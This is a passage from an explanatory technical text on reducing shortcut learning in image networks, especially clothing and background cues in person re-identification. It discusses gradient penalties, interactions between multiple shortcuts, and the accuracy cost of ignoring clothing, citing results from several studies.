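where **z** is the embedding, *s* is the score computed from it, and ∇*s* shows how the score would change if the embedding moved slightly. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network may still encode the background, but pays for using it.

In the earlier model with two weights, the colour direction is (1, 0), so this penalty is λ times the square of the colour weight. After the first training step, the colour weight was 1.5 and the identity weight was 0.5, and the identity weight had almost stopped growing. A strong penalty would push the colour weight back towards zero. The margin would then fall from 5 to about 0.5, and the identity weight would start to grow again, as it would if Ana and Bea had worn grey.

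When all layers of a pretrained network could change during training, different versions of the penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of between 93 and 97.7 per cent, compared with 51.6 for ordinary training. Fel and colleagues also trained a network on balanced data. Its accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so the best version of the penalty was at most 2.3 points below it and the weakest at most 7. The researchers also describe the results with the pretrained layers frozen as close to balanced training.

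However, the training set did not resolve the ambiguity by itself. The 64 pairs showed the network what changes when the background changes but the bird doesn't, which the exceptions normally show. The advantage is that the pairs were few and needed no bird labels. For person search, engineers could photograph volunteers in two outfits, but a single direction is unlikely to describe clothing, because changing from red to blue differs from changing from a coat to a shirt. They would need several directions, and would have to apply the penalty to the similarity between two images instead of a class score.

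A fixed penalty can also fail because the network can learn to encode the background in a new direction, so Fel and colleagues recalculated **v** every 100 training steps. They also tested methods that try to erase the background from the embedding. After one of these, a linear classifier could barely detect the background in the middle of the network, but a more flexible classifier still could. Two layers later, the linear classifier could detect it too. If one classifier can't detect a cue, that is therefore weak evidence that the cue is gone, and the same applies to the adversarial training in *DIFFER*.

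### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these experiments address one shortcut, but a photograph of a person contains several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network classifies cars by body type, but the background and another object in the picture also correlate with the label. The training set has 8,000 pictures, half from each class. The researchers found that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet. They proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method to reduce reliance on several shortcuts together.

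By contrast, in the camera-trace experiments of 2026, a correction trained only on JPEG settings also reduced interference from the type of camera. One explanation is that compression and camera settings leave similar traces, while a background and a separate object have less in common. A network may encode the similar traces in overlapping ways, so that suppressing one also suppresses the other.

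Alavi shows how a single correction can both help and harm. Suppose the linear model gives identity a weight of 1.4, and background and clothing 2.2 each. Each cue adds its weight to the score when it supports the right label and subtracts it when it doesn't. The model answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Which cues mislead | Before | After removing clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.8 | 3.6 |
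| Background | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Clothing | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Both | −3.0 | −0.8 |

Removing clothing improves the worst case from −3.0 to −0.8, though the answer is still wrong. When only the background misleads, removing clothing turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because the clothing no longer offsets the background. Removing the background as well would give 1.4 in every row. Alavi proves for this model that worst-group accuracy never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, although accuracy on individual groups can fall.

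In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4 per cent of the changes in group accuracy. Deep networks trained on artificial and real pictures also showed the predicted pattern. But when the edits covered half of the training examples, only 35 per cent of the predicted losses occurred, so the effect depends on how thoroughly the edits remove a shortcut.

In the table, the weight on the background never changes. Accuracy falls because a helpful cue has gone, not because the model relies more on the background. That reliance can also grow, however, because a dominant cue limits how much the model learns from weaker ones during training. If red coats no longer reduce the loss, training pushes the network more strongly to learn both the face and the wall. A counterfactual test can separate the two explanations. If changing the wall moves the scores more than it did before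 the correction, reliance on the wall has grown.

Little is known about how shortcuts interact in real networks. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, reports cases where performance with a strong and a weak shortcut together fell between the results for each alone. It suggests that the weak shortcut may have reduced reliance on the strong one, but leaves the question open. Steinmann and colleagues warn that tests of known shortcuts can't show whether a corrected model now uses relevant evidence or an unknown shortcut. After training a network to ignore clothing, an engineer should therefore test again for reliance on the background, camera and accessories, both separately and in combination.

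### The cost when clothes have not changed

Ignoring clothing should reduce accuracy when clothing is good evidence. Suppose identity evidence is right 80 per cent of the time and clothing 90 per cent, with independent errors. A model that weighs both correctly follows the clothing whenever they disagree, so it is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model that ignores clothing. The drop in accuracy disappears only if the identity evidence is good enough to make clothing unnecessary, or if training the network to ignore clothes also teaches it to use identity cues better.

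Gu and colleagues measured both conditions. The table shows rank-1 accuracy for identity training alone and for CAL.

| Test | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 99.8% → 100% | 45.6% → 55.2% |
| PRCC, head and feet removed | 96.7% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 24.5% |
| VC-Clothes | 94.1% → 95.1% | 67.3% → 81.4% |

The score fell only on the test without heads and feet, by 0.8 points. That test is also the closest to a search in which faces are hidden and clothing must provide much of the evidence. The ordinary PRCC test is too easy to reveal a loss, as the scores in *MINER* also showed. CSCI scored 100 per cent on the PRCC test both before and after its correction.

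As Gu and colleagues increased ε on LTCC, accuracy with unchanged clothes generally fell, while accuracy with changed clothes rose quickly and then fluctuated. They chose 0.1 as a compromise, so the small drop in accuracy in the table doesn't mean that a network could ignore clothing completely with an equally small drop.

CAL also improved rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 92.2 to 94.5 per cent and on MSMT17 from 67.8 to 79.7. These gains don't measure whether the model ignores clothes, because each person in those tests has only one outfit and CAL reduces to another form of identity loss. When the researchers added triplet loss to both CAL and the baseline, CAL's advantage shrank to 0.2 and 0.8 points.

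Keeping context separate may be better than discarding it. Iodice and Mikolajczyk trained one network to suppress camera information and another to emphasise it, then joined their embeddings. On Market-1501, the combination had a rank-1 accuracy of 89.9 per cent, compared with 87.2 for the suppressing network alone and 87.0 for an ordinary one. Iodice and Mikolajczyk did not test a pair of ordinary networks, so some of this gain may come from using two. Applied to clothing, the same arrangement would also let an operator include it in a search of the past hour and leave it out of a search covering several months.
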